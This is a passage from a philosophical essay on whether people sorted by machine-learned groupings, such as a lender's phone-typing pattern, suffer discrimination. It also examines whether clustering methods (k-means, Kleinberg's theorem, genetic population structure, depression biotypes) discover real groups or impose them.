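Suppose the delivery company unlawfully withheld its workers' wages, and that is why 54 of the 100 default. The typing pattern predicts default only because of that wrong. If the lender refuses everyone who fits the pattern, workers who lost their wages are then refused loans as a result. Eidelson's criticism is weaker here than in the prisoner's case, because the state's test would be useful even without child abuse, but the typing pattern would not help the lender predict default if the company had paid its workers.

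This gives the 100 workers a complaint, but not the other 700, who merely resemble them in how they use their phones. It also does not help all 100 equally, because the 46 who would have repaid lose a loan they could afford, while some of the other 54 might have ended up deeper in debt.

Hellman's theory has a bigger problem when the lender doesn't know why its grouping works. Hellman says that decision-makers should go by the best evidence they have, and that their reason not to act on a correlation is stronger the more likely it is that injustice explains it. There is plenty of evidence that injustice explains many differences by race and sex. The lender has no such evidence about typing habits unless it investigates, so a lender that never investigates would have less reason not to use its grouping than one that does. To avoid this result, the theory would need to include a duty to investigate,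 at least when refusing loans does serious harm.

An investigation might find that the company went bankrupt through bad luck and that nobody wronged the workers. Hellman isn't sure whether people also have a reason to avoid compounding misfortune. The difference may matter little to a worker who can't pay her rent, and Eidelson's concern for the badly off applies whether workers were wronged or unlucky.

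### Protecting individuals instead of new groups

The philosopher Jannik Zeiser considers groupings that mean even less to people than typing habits, such as being born on a Tuesday. He thinks the word "discrimination" applies to such a group only if it is systematically disadvantaged. A new group could meet this condition without having a name. But nobody has the information to tell whether any group that exists only in models meets it, so it is hard to know which groups to protect. Zeiser concludes that we should instead prevent algorithms from placing disproportionate burdens on particular individuals.

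The lack of evidence is a good reason not to add "people who type in short bursts" to a statute, but a weaker reason to think such groups don't exist. Companies rarely publish their models, and nobody can survey people who don't know they belong to the same group. It is also unclear what "systematically" requires. The lender refuses the 800 every time they apply, but only for one product. If a disadvantage were systematic only when several companies imposed it, Zeiser's condition would be close to Lippert-Rasmussen's salience condition, except that nobody would have to perceive the group.

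His proposal has an advantage when companies use different groupings. Suppose a bank, a landlord and an employer each use a model that rejects 8 percent of people, and the three groupings are unrelated. The chance of being rejected by all three is 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 1 in 2,000, so among 10,000 people about five would get no loan, no flat and no job. A study of any one grouping would miss these five, because they have nothing in common except their rejections. The bank couldn't identify them from its own records either, because each is one of 800 people it refused. Kathleen Creel and Hellman are also concerned about people whom many algorithms exclude at once, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens.

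## Views based on personal control and on repeated exclusion

A woman whom the lender refuses could complain that nothing she might have done would have changed the decision, or that every other lender refused her too. Neither complaint depends on any group's standing in society. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter has developed the first into a theory of what is wrong with many learned groupings, and Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel have done the same with the second.

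### Criteria that nobody can act on

An immutable trait is one that a person can't change, such as her age or ethnic origin. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that a criterion can be just as much outside a person's control because a model learned it. She writes about what she calls algorithmic groups, which a model creates or uses and which don't correlate with any protected ground. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others make no sense to people, such as a group whose members move a computer mouse in similar ways.

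Wachter thinks supporters of most theories of equality want people to be able to get an education, a job, a home or a loan, and to plan their lives with those goals in mind. For example, a pupil who knows that universities look at grades can study harder. She therefore thinks criteria for important decisions should be stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and should have a proven or at least intuitive connection to the decision. She gives five reasons why people can't plan around a learned grouping, and calls the result artificial immutability.

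The first reason is opacity. An applicant who doesn't know that screen brightness counts can't use it to improve her chances, even though she could easily change it. Vagueness has a similar effect. A bank may tell applicants that it considers their Facebook friends and their behaviour online, but not which friends help an application or how much they matter. Instability is a problem even for people who have full information. If a lender retrains its model every month, habits that helped an applicant one month may count against her the next.

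Wachter's fourth source is involuntariness and invisibility. Some employers use software that analyses faces in job interviews and can track eye movements and small muscle responses. Applicants may not notice the measurement, and those who know about it still can't do much to control their eyes, so Wachter doubts that disclosure alone would help. Her last source is the lack of a social concept. A model might group people by signals from the motion sensor in their phones. There is no word for such a group, so even someone who saw the model's formula wouldn't know what sort of person it picks out or how to leave the group.

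Opacity and vagueness depend on what a company tells people, so they can affect any criterion. If a bank refuses everyone who earns less than €30,000 but keeps the rule secret, income is artificially immutable for its applicants. Once the bank publishes the rule, income is no longer artificially immutable, because some applicants can look for better-paid work or wait for a raise. Publishing a rule about eye movements would make much less difference, because people have little control over them.

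All five sources apply to the 800. They don't know about the pattern, and they would learn little if the lender told them it considers "how you use your phone". The pattern may change when the lender retrains its model, few people choose their typing rhythm, and nobody has a name for the group. On Wachter's account, unlike most of the theories about social standing, even the first woman the lender refuses has a complaint.

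### Why Wachter rejects relevance as a test

Wachter rejects the seemingly simpler requirement that criteria be relevant, partly because discrimination can itself be relevant to a business's goals, as it is for a restaurant owner with racist customers.

Her other reason is specific to machine learning, which companies use to find connections people would miss. A system might discover that applicants who like the colour green repay their loans more often, and liking green would then be relevant to lending. Wachter writes that "AI can make everything relevant", so a relevance test would permit any grouping a company wanted to use.

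"Everything" is an exaggeration. Suppose a lender checks 1,000 features that have no connection with repayment, using the usual statistical test, which passes 5 percent of useless features by chance. About 50 will look relevant. If the lender checks these 50 again on new borrowers, two or three will pass, and a third check would probably eliminate them. Liking green would keep passing only if people who like green really did repay more often.

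A correlation can last and still be a strange basis for a decision, so the relevance test remains inadequate. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan extend their example of the coach who picks runners by sneaker colour. Suppose runners with bigger feet are faster, and the only sneaker supplier makes small sizes red and large sizes blue. The coach will get a faster team by choosing runners in blue sneakers for as long as the supplier keeps these colours, but a fast runner with small feet could still object.

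A stricter test would require a causal connection. A low income makes it harder to repay a loan, while a dim screen doesn't. Wachter's argument about green doesn't affect this test, and she comes close to accepting the test when she asks for a proven connection between a criterion and a decision. She rejects the idea that correlation is enough. Her alternative, an "intuitive" connection, is less convincing because people in Ilyas's experiments couldn't see features that helped predict what was in a photo.

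### Is control what matters?

Many fair criteria are beyond a person's control. Airlines may require pilots to have good eyesight, basketball teams may prefer tall players, and laws against child labour depend on age. People have some control over whether they practise a religion or become pregnant, but an employer shouldn't expect them to give up their religion or avoid pregnancy to get a job.

Wachter discusses these cases. She thinks criteria should generally be within people's control but allows exceptions, for example for genuine job requirements. She also says her theory establishes only that people lack control, not whether a company is justified in using the criterion. Under her theory, the 800 therefore have a complaint that the lender has to answer, but we can't determine from the theory alone whether the lender can justify its decision.

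Some of her examples suggest that lack of control isn't always the main problem. She cites a report that job applicants did better if they applied through the Chrome browser instead of the one that came with their computer. An applicant who knew this could install Chrome in a few minutes, so the criterion would be entirely within their control, but it would still be a silly reason to reject someone.

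Control over a trait also differs from responsibility for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss Barbara Kiviat's research on US state laws that limit how car insurers use customers' credit records. Many of these laws make exceptions for events such as the death of a spouse. A widow who fell behind on her bills may be able to repair her credit within a few years, so her record isn't immutable. The law protects her because the damage wasn't her fault.

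Giving people control can also make a criterion useless, as it would if applicants learned the lender's pattern and turned up their screen brightness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this gaming, which means changing a feature without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict. Savings are different, because an applicant who saves more to impress the lender also has more money to repay it. So the lender can't answer Wachter's complaint just by disclosing its rule. It would have to use criteria that applicants can meet by doing things that help them repay. Even then, some applicants would find the criteria much harder to meet than others would, just as moving to a better neighbourhood is easier for a rich applicant than for a poor one.

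### Does one arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single private employer or lender usually doesn't wrong anyone by deciding arbitrarily. Suppose a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. A candidate in black laces would probably feel wronged, and the paper tests that complaint by examining what the candidate could mean by "arbitrary."

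She might mean that the decision was unpredictable. People have an interest in being able to plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that anyone has a general right to predictable employers. If the manager advertised certain qualifications and she spent weeks preparing an application based on them, he may have wronged her, but the wrong would be something like breaking a promise.

She might mean instead that no rule constrained the decision. This complaint hardly applies to a model, which applies a rule to every case. She could add that the rule should be one she can understand. Creel and Hellman agree that explanations are valuable. An explanation can expose a decision based on race, show people what to improve, or let a woman point out that her file wrongly records a bankruptcy. These are good reasons to explain decisions, but they don't imply that using a rule too complicated to explain is wrong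 in itself.

The remaining possibility is that the decision was unreasonable, which could mean several things. If the candidate means that it was bad for the public or for her, she is assuming that the manager has a duty to serve those interests. Perhaps he does, but then the wrong is that he neglected his duty, not that he was arbitrary. Creel and Hellman think she most plausibly means that the decision didn't serve the manager's own goals, since shoelaces don't help him find good workers.

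Creel and Hellman make this complaint more precise before they reject it. A good worker whom a screening tool misses can't call the tool arbitrary for that reason alone, because every tool makes mistakes and the manager has to judge it over many cases. Nor can she object if he had good evidence for the tool and it later proved not to work. Her complaint has to be that he used a method that his own evidence suggested was bad for him. Creel and Hellman find this an odd thing to complain about, because people ought to consider how their choices affect others but don't owe it to others to pursue their own interests efficiently.

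She could also appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike, but people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but not equally suitable for a men's basketball team. If the manager wants good widget makers and rejects one of two equally good ones, he has again failed to serve his own purpose, a complaint Creel and Hellman have already answered.

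The lender's accounts support them. If each repaid loan earns €100, refusing the 800 saves the lender money, so the rule isn't arbitrary in this sense. If each earns €150, the same rule costs the lender €9,600, and a lender that knew this would be acting arbitrarily. Yet the woman it refuses has the same phone, typing rhythm and need for a loan in both cases. It would be strange if the lender wronged her only when its profit margin was higher.

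### Reasons owed out of respect

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold institutions to a higher standard. They call a decision-making scheme legitimate if it is morally justifiable to use it at all, and they think people should settle that question before comparing how the scheme treats different groups. In their view, a model that decides on loans replaces a bureaucracy with written rules, files and appeals, rather than a single loan officer's judgment. Organisations adopted those procedures partly because officials could be inconsistent or unable to explain their decisions.

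They accept that American private companies generally have no legal duty to make well-reasoned decisions. But they argue that when a decision matters a great deal to someone, making it by coin toss or sneaker colour disrespects her. They don't think it makes much difference that she could try another employer or lender.

Creel and Hellman could repeat that nobody owes it to an applicant to run a business well. That answers the claim that a lender has a duty to be efficient, but respect may require something other than efficiency. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. A lender with such a duty would owe the applicant attention to her case, whether or not this raised its profits. Creel and Hellman already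 accept that a lender should take her interests into account, but the two sides still disagree about whether she can demand a good reason from one lender when she could apply to others.

Public bodies are an easier case. American law often requires a rational basis for government decisions, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trace this to the government's monopoly over many of them. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) mentions immigration, where a country deliberately has only one decision-maker. An applicant rejected by the immigration service can't apply to a competing one. Monopoly doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. If a city had two housing offices, neither could allocate flats by shoe colour, because both would be acting for all the city's residents.

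Private companies are supposed to face competition instead. If the lender's rule costs it €9,600, a rival could earn that sum by lending to the 800. But the rival would have to know that they are worth lending to, and it won't learn this if it uses the same model.

For decisions with serious consequences, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan expect an institution to explain how its predictions relate to goals that everyone affected can accept, check that the predictions are accurate, and give people a way to get a different decision. They ask less of a bank that uses a model to detect credit card fraud, since American cardholders are liable for at most $50 under certain conditions and the bank bears most of the cost of a mistake. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) attributes a stricter view to Wang and colleagues, who would presume that any important decision based on this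 kind of prediction is illegitimate, because the predictions often miss the real goal, fail when circumstances change and are hard to contest.

The lender does fairly well on the first two requirements. Avoiding bad loans is an acceptable goal, and its trial showed that the 800 default more often, at least this year. It does badly on the last requirement. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment of people who needed a carer at home. In answer to a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. A human official who heard this would have seen the mistake at once, but the software had no place for the information. The lender's application form may have no place for payslips either, though an applicant could easily send hers.

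### When every lender uses the same rule

Creel and Hellman tolerate arbitrary groupings unless they lead every institution to refuse the same people. In their example, a model's training data includes only a few Williams College graduates, all of whom happened to default, so the model learns to reject Williams graduates. If every bank uses the model, these graduates can't borrow, even though attending Williams doesn't make people worse at repaying loans.

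This could happen even if each bank built its own model, because companies often train their models on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that deep learning systems in American medicine were trained mostly on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. Systems trained on the same data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Exclusion from a whole sector is a serious harm if the sector is important. It can leave someone with less freedom, fewer chances to develop her abilities, or a lower position in society, and Creel and Hellman expect many moral theories to object to it on one of these grounds. Whoever causes this harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one because it doesn't even benefit the companies that use it. A profitable rule provides some justification, but perhaps not enough. The lender gains about €36 per good borrower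 refused whatever other lenders do, while the borrower's loss grows from the trouble of a second application to having no loan at all if the other lenders refuse her too.

Creel and Hellman therefore think the problem is the repetition of the same exclusion, not arbitrariness. On this view, a lender's duties to an applicant depend on what its competitors do, which the lender may not know.

Suppose two lenders each refuse 8 percent of the same 10,000 applicants. If they use the same model, both refuse the same 800 people. If they use unrelated models, only 64 people are refused by both, while another 1,472 get a loan from one lender but not the other. The lenders make 1,600 refusals either way, but far fewer people end up without a loan when the models are unrelated.

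Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this reasoning doesn't apply to jobs. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be unemployed however many algorithms the employers use. A candidate whom one employer ranks second may well get the next job, even if both employers use the same ranking, because the first choice has already been hired. A shared algorithm also doesn't increase the risk of unemployment for a candidate about whom we know nothing in advance. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of getting no job, whether or not the employers share a ranking. Hedden and Raghavan add that it may be easier to find and correct bias in one algorithm than in many.

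They accept that a fixed cutoff changes the result, since fewer people then fall below every cutoff when the algorithms differ. But for jobs this would mean that using different algorithms creates extra jobs, which they see no reason to expect. The cutoff model fits loans better. A lender that considers another applicant safe can often raise more money and lend to her as well. If it has a fixed sum to lend, it is more like an employer, and refusing one applicant means accepting another.

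Creel has since put more weight on what happens to one person over time. She warns in the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, that someone who encounters the same model repeatedly may be wrongly rejected "again and again". Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) study how similar outcomes are for job applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm wouldn't keep rejecting the same people, because it would respond to new qualifications and recent work. That may be true of a good hiring tool, but the lender's model uses typing rhythm. A woman could pay off her debts and double her income, and the model would still place her among the 800. Repeated exclusion is therefore most likely when a criterion is artificially immutable in Wachter's sense.

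### Should lenders randomise?

Creel and Hellman suggest making refusals less uniform by choosing at random among equally good models for each application. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer instead chooses a model at random for each application, both Juan and Alice get some interviews, and the employers lose nothing.

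The lender could do the same with a second, equally accurate model that picks out 300 of the same people and 500 others. It would refuse those 300 every time and another 1,000 half the time, so it would still refuse 800 people on average and avoid 96 defaults. If ten lenders did this independently, all ten would refuse each of the 300, but only about one of the 1,000. If all ten used the first model alone, they would all refuse the same 800 people.

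Hedden and Raghavan describe a later argument by Creel that the people a uniform system excludes could reasonably reject it if an alternative imposes little burden and excludes fewer people, rather than just excluding others instead. Randomising seems to meet this condition for loans, but it doesn't for a fixed number of jobs, where Juan's extra interviews may keep somebody else from getting one.

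The proposal to randomise creates difficulties for the other two views. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan regard inconsistency as a form of arbitrariness, and randomising could give two applicants with identical records different answers from the same lender on the same day. Wachter counts instability among the things that stop people from planning, and people cannot plan around a random choice. Creel and Hellman can reply that randomising serves a purpose, since it spreads opportunities at no cost to the lender, and that each refusal still follows from a model that predicts well. For a woman who needs one loan, a fair chance at each of ten lenders is worth more than consistent treatment by all of them. But the 300 people whom both models pick out would gain nothing from randomising, and would need a lender that considered other information.

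## Does clustering discover groups of people or impose them?

In clustering, nobody specifies the groups in advance, so it seems more likely than other kinds of machine learning to find groups that already exist. Whether it does find them matters most to people who want classifications to match the world. If it can, a learned grouping could meet Khalidi's or Slater's standard for a real kind. Brigandt and Ludwig would expect the analyst's aims to shape the result. Social constructionists can accept either answer, since a program might discover a group that people had created by treating its members differently. Wachter's theory and Creel and Hellman's hardly depend on the answer, because they are about what a refused applicant can do and where else she can go.

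### Four applicants and two units

K-means sorts people into k groups around centre points, which it moves until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between people and their groups' centres.

Suppose a lender wants to divide four applicants into two groups by age and savings.

| Applicant | Age | Savings in thousands of euros | Savings in hundreds of euros |
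|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 25 | 2 | 20 |
| Emil | 25 | 8 | 80 |
| Fay | 45 | 2 | 20 |
| Gus | 45 | 8 | 80 |

The lender first records savings in thousands, and the program happens to place its starting centres on Dora and Gus. Emil is 6 away from Dora and 20 from Gus, so he joins Dora. Fay joins Gus for the same reason. The centres then move to the middle of each pair, at (25, 5) and (45, 5). Everyone is now 3 away from their own centre and about 20 from the other, so the program stops, having grouped the applicants by age.

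If the lender records savings in hundreds of euros instead, Emil is 60 away from Dora and only 20 from Gus. The program then puts Emil with Gus and Fay with Dora, grouping the applicants by savings, even though nobody's age or savings have changed.

Analysts usually deal with this by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. Here that places the four applicants at the corners of a square, so grouping by age is exactly as good as grouping by savings, and the starting centres determine which grouping the lender gets. Starting centres can matter even when one grouping is much better. With savings in thousands, a program that uses Dora and Emil as starting centres ends with the grouping by savings, where the squared distances add up to 400, compared with 36 for the grouping by age. Analysts therefore try many sets of starting centres and keep the best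 result.

Dividing by the standard deviation is also a choice about what matters. It treats a typical difference in age as equal to a typical difference in savings, which may be wrong for the lender's purpose. The lender had already chosen to record age and savings but not, say, rent. In a neural network, training sets the scales of the embedding, so they depend on what the network learned to predict. Applicants who cluster together in a network that predicts default may be scattered in one that predicts who will open a savings account.

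### Why similarity needs weights

The lender can't avoid choosing variables by counting everything that two applicants have in common, as Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. He called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* also gives a shorter version by Nelson Goodman, which treats every possible set of things as a property that its members share.

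The four applicants can form 16 sets, including the empty one, because each person can be either in or out (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Dora and Emil are together in four of them: the pair itself, the pair with Fay, the pair with Gus, and the set of all four. Dora and Gus are also together in four, although they differ in both age and savings. The same is true of any two applicants, because once both are in, each of the other two can be in or out, which gives four sets. In general, any two of n things are together in 2ⁿ⁻² sets.

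One simple measure of resemblance is the number of properties two people share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Dora and Emil share four sets, and each belongs to four more without the other, so their resemblance is 4/12, or one third. The result is the same for Dora and Gus, and would be the same for any two people in a crowd of 10,000.

Blumson considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to deny that every description corresponds to a property, so that "is Dora or Gus" doesn't count as one, much as many people would like to rule out "grue". He argues that many theories that limit properties in this way still lead to the absurd result. He prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. Goodman thought importance varied too much with context and interest to determine which things resemble each other.

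The lender can't avoid weighting the variables, since even k-means on just age and savings gives every other variable zero weight. But some weights are better than others. A lender that wants to know who could survive a month without pay has good reason to give heavy weight to savings, but not to the first letter of applicants' surnames.

### Kleinberg's three conditions

After choosing a measure of distance, the lender still needs a rule for turning distances into groups. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) proved that no such rule can meet three seemingly reasonable conditions at once.

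Scale invariance requires that the groups stay the same when the analyst multiplies every distance by the same number, as when changing from metres to feet. Changing the unit for savings alone is different, because it alters some distances more than others. Richness requires that every possible division of the people result from some set of distances. Consistency requires that the groups stay the same if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart.

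To see why these conditions conflict, suppose a rule met all three. Richness means that the rule puts all four applicants in one group for some set of distances, A, and divides them into two pairs for another set, B. If we divide every distance in B by the same large enough number, each becomes smaller than the corresponding distance in A. Scale invariance requires the rule to still give two pairs. But we could also get these smaller distances by shrinking the ones in A, where everyone is in one group, so consistency requires the rule to give one group. The rule can't give both, so no rule can meet all three conditions.

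*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) describes consistency as the most disputed condition. When the members of a group move closer together, they may form two tight clumps with a gap between them, and splitting the group would then be sensible. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) argues that richness is also less natural than it looks. The conflict disappears if a rule may split a group that has tightened and never has to put every person in a separate group. K-means with a fixed k doesn't meet the richness condition, because a lender that asks for two groups will never get three.

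Kuroda and colleagues keep close versions of all three conditions but use hierarchical clustering, which produces a tree of groups within groups. The tree can contain both a large group and the two clumps inside it, so the method doesn't have to choose between them. They proved that infinitely many hierarchical methods meet the conditions. Several popular ones don't, including Ward's method, which merges the groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. If three applicants are equally alike, any method that always merges exactly two groups at a time also has to pair two of them first, and something like their order in the file determines which two.

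The methods that meet the conditions can disagree widely, but Kuroda and colleagues showed that they all find any group whose members are close enough to one another and far enough from everyone else. Kleinberg's theorem therefore doesn't show that clusters are invented. The choice of method matters most when the gaps between people are small, which is more likely for the 800 applicants if they are just the top 8 percent of a smooth scale. Kuroda and colleagues also take the distances as given, so the lender can't use their result to decide whether to measure savings in hundreds or thousands.

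### Watson and Sterkenburg on natural kinds

The philosopher David Watson claimed in 2023 that people learn to identify natural kinds by using clustering algorithms or "something very much like them". He didn't mean that whatever a program finds is a natural kind. He also rejected the idea that natural kinds are whatever clustering would find in ideal conditions, since some kinds may be impossible to compute. On his view, the right number of groups depends on the question, so different groupings of the same data can both be right. For example, a program may separate cats from dogs if it sorts pet photos into two groups, and separate breeds if it sorts them into four.

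Tom Sterkenburg, another philosopher, objected that the result of clustering depends mainly on the analyst's measure of similarity. A program may recover a natural kind if the data and the measure are well chosen, and won't if they are badly chosen, so the program itself doesn't explain the success. He added that clustering has no clear standard of success because nobody has the correct groups to compare with the clusters, whereas a prediction of default can be checked against what the borrower did. He cited Kleinberg's theorem as a reason to doubt that theory could supply a standard.

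Watson (2023) made two points in response in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary*, as reported by Mollema (2024) in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. The first is that the measure of similarity is part of the algorithm. Someone also has to choose what programs that learn from labelled examples should minimise, and if none of these choices counted as part of an algorithm, little of it would be left. The second is that people can test clusters for stability and generalisation. A cluster is stable if it reappears when the analyst slightly changes the data, such as by leaving some people out. It generalises if it also appears among new people.

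Mollema thinks Sterkenburg was too severe, because whether a grouping is a natural kind is an empirical question and an imperfect method can still help scientists answer it. Mollema also thinks Watson was too optimistic, because everyday classification doesn't follow scientific kinds very closely. People use the word "water" for liquids that contain a lot besides H2O. Mollema would therefore drop the word "natural" and say only that clustering helps us identify kinds. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart, suggests more modestly that algorithms construct clusters and somebody else has to decide whether a cluster is a natural kind. Watson largely allows for this, since he expects researchers to check clusters by other means. Cancer researchers, for example, check whether patients in different clusters survive for different lengths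 of time.

Sterkenburg's objection fits the four applicants, because the unit for savings determined who was grouped with whom. It is less convincing for 10,000 applicants who form two clumps with almost nobody in between. The lender chose the variables and units but didn't choose the gap, and another lender using the same variables and units might have found no gap among its own applicants.

But a grouping can pass both of Watson's tests even when there is no gap between the groups. Suppose applicants are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and the lender uses k-means to sort them into two groups. The centres settle near 0.25 and 0.75, so the boundary falls at about 0.5. It hardly moves if the lender leaves out a random tenth of the applicants, and next year's applicants will divide at about the same point. The grouping is stable and generalises, but an applicant at 0.49 has far more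 in common with one at 0.51 than with most of her own group.

### Genetic clusters and geography

The best-known dispute over whether a program discovered groups of people is about genetics. In *Genetic Structure of Human Populations* (2002), Rosenberg, Pritchard and colleagues studied 1,056 people from 52 populations at 377 places in the genome where DNA varies a lot between individuals. They used STRUCTURE, a program that isn't told where anyone comes from. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the program estimates what share of each person's ancestry comes from each cluster.

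The researchers identified six main clusters. Five corresponded to Africa, Europe with western and southern Asia, East Asia, Oceania, and the Americas. Yet differences between individuals within the same population accounted for 93 to 95 percent of genetic variation, while differences among the major groups accounted for only 3 to 5 percent.

These findings are compatible because many small differences can add up. Suppose that 60 percent of people in one region carry a certain variant, compared with 40 percent in another region of the same size. The difference between the regions accounts for 4 percent of the variation, and guessing a person's region from this variant alone would be right 60 percent of the time. With 21 independent variants like this, choosing the region that most of them point to is right about 83 percent of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98 percent of the time.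 A program can therefore sort people almost perfectly even though the groups barely differ on any single variant. The same could happen when a lender uses hundreds of weak clues about phone use. Being able to pick out a group therefore doesn't show that its members differ from other people in any way that matters.

In *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity* (2004), David Serre and Svante Pääbo argued that human genetic variation is mostly gradual and that the clusters came from uneven sampling. Researchers who collect DNA at a few distant points along a gradient will find separate groups because they left out the people who live in between. When Serre and Pääbo reran STRUCTURE on more evenly spread samples, it assigned people to clusters less firmly.

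However, *Re-situations of scientific knowledge*, a case study of the dispute, explains that Serre and Pääbo kept the software but changed both the data and the model at once. The original analysis assumed the frequencies of genetic variants are correlated between populations, as expected if all populations descend from common ancestors. Serre and Pääbo assumed no such correlation. They also used fewer people, and two of their samples had about 90 people and only 20 genetic markers.

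Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design* (2005). They expanded the data to 993 markers for 1,048 people and ran the program 367,220 times, varying one choice while holding the others fixed. How evenly the sample covered the globe explained on average about 5 percent of the variation in how firmly the program placed people in clusters. The number of markers explained 45 percent and the number of people 51 percent. The assumption about correlated frequencies also made a considerable difference, but they had a good reason for making it.

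All these samples came from the same set of populations, so the researchers couldn't fill the gaps between them. A different analysis in the paper helps with this. The researchers compared pairs of populations and found that genetic distance increased steadily with geographic distance, but jumped when an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara lay between them. Their formula was

genetic distance = 0.0032 + 0.0049 × D + 0.0153 × B,

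where D is the distance in thousands of kilometres and B is 1 if there is a barrier and 0 if there isn't. Crossing a barrier therefore adds as much genetic distance as travelling about 3,100 kilometres on the same side of it. Adding barriers to the formula raised the share of variation it explained only from 69 to 73 percent, so most of the pattern is a gradient. Two populations, the Hazara of Pakistan and the Uygur of western China, were split evenly between the European and western Asian cluster and the East Asian one, and their genetic distances showed no jump.

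Serre and Pääbo were right that human variation is largely gradual, but that doesn't make the clusters artefacts of sampling. The program detected small but real jumps in that variation.

### How many clusters are there?

The number of clusters, K, is much harder to defend as a discovery. According to *The bioinformatics of genetic origins*, when K was set at 2, the program put Africa, Europe, the Middle East and Central and South Asia in one cluster and everyone else in the other. Each increase in K split one of the existing clusters. The sixth cluster in the 2002 study was the Kalash, an isolated population in Pakistan, rather than a region. With more than six clusters, repeated runs gave different answers.

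Repeated runs also produced different clusters at some smaller values of K. In the 2005 study, Rosenberg and colleagues clustered the full data ten times for each K. At K = 5, two of the ten runs separated the Surui, a small population in Brazil, instead of Oceania. At K = 6, the run that fitted the data best divided Native Americans into a northern and a southern cluster, while the other nine separated a group roughly corresponding to the Kalash.

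The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer has used the five-cluster result in his work on whether race is biologically real. *The risk of biological race* objects that scientists decide how many groups the program produces, and that it is unclear why people from Central and South Asia should count as one continental population with Europeans. Researchers still have to choose the number of groups, K, when they have more data, as they did in *Population Structure in a Comprehensive Genomic Data Set on Human Microsatellite Variation*, a 2013 study of 5,795 people from 267 populations. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote in 2005 that their evidence for clusters doesn't support any particular concept of "biological race".

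The objection is right about the number five but doesn't affect the jumps. A researcher can use the program to learn that it is easier to divide people at the Himalayas than at some line across France, but not to justify stopping at five groups instead of two or six, because each number of groups describes the same jumps in more or less detail.

### Subtypes of depression

Patients diagnosed with depression can have quite different symptoms and respond to different treatments, so psychiatrists would like to know whether depression is really several conditions. In 2017, Andrew Drysdale and colleagues reported four subtypes, which they called biotypes, based on brain scans. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry*, a 2020 review, calls the results promising and notes that the whole project included scans of more than 1,100 patients and healthy people.

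The four subtypes came from 220 patients. Scans of each patient at rest measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together, which gave about 35,000 connections per person. The researchers kept only the connections that correlated best with symptoms, fewer than 200. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which, as *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* explains, looks for the combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly with each other, in this case brain connections and symptoms. They scored each patient on the two best combinations of connections and used hierarchical clustering to sort the patients into four groups. The groups responded differently to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that uses magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain. In another 92 patients, the subtypes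 had symptoms similar to those in the first 220.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both. At first the results looked just as good. The two best combinations of connections had correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 with symptoms, where 1 is perfect.

Dinga and colleagues then shuffled the data so that each patient's scan was paired with someone else's symptoms, and repeated the shuffling and analysis 1,999 times. Shuffling removed any link between brain and symptoms, but correlations as high as 0.99 were still common. With 150 connections, 17 symptoms and only 187 patients, the method could nearly always find some combination that fitted. When the researchers worked out the combinations from nine tenths of the patients and tested them on the remaining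 tenth, the average correlations fell to near zero (0.07 and −0.07).

The evidence for the clusters was no stronger. Three groups scored best on a standard measure of how well groups separate, but a clustering program always returns groups, and some number of groups always scores best. So the researchers simulated patients from a single bell-shaped distribution with no clusters in it and ran the same program on them. About 45 percent of these simulations scored at least as well as the real patients on one measure of separation, and 19 percent did on another. Leaving out one real patient and repeating the procedure could also change which of the other patients were grouped together.

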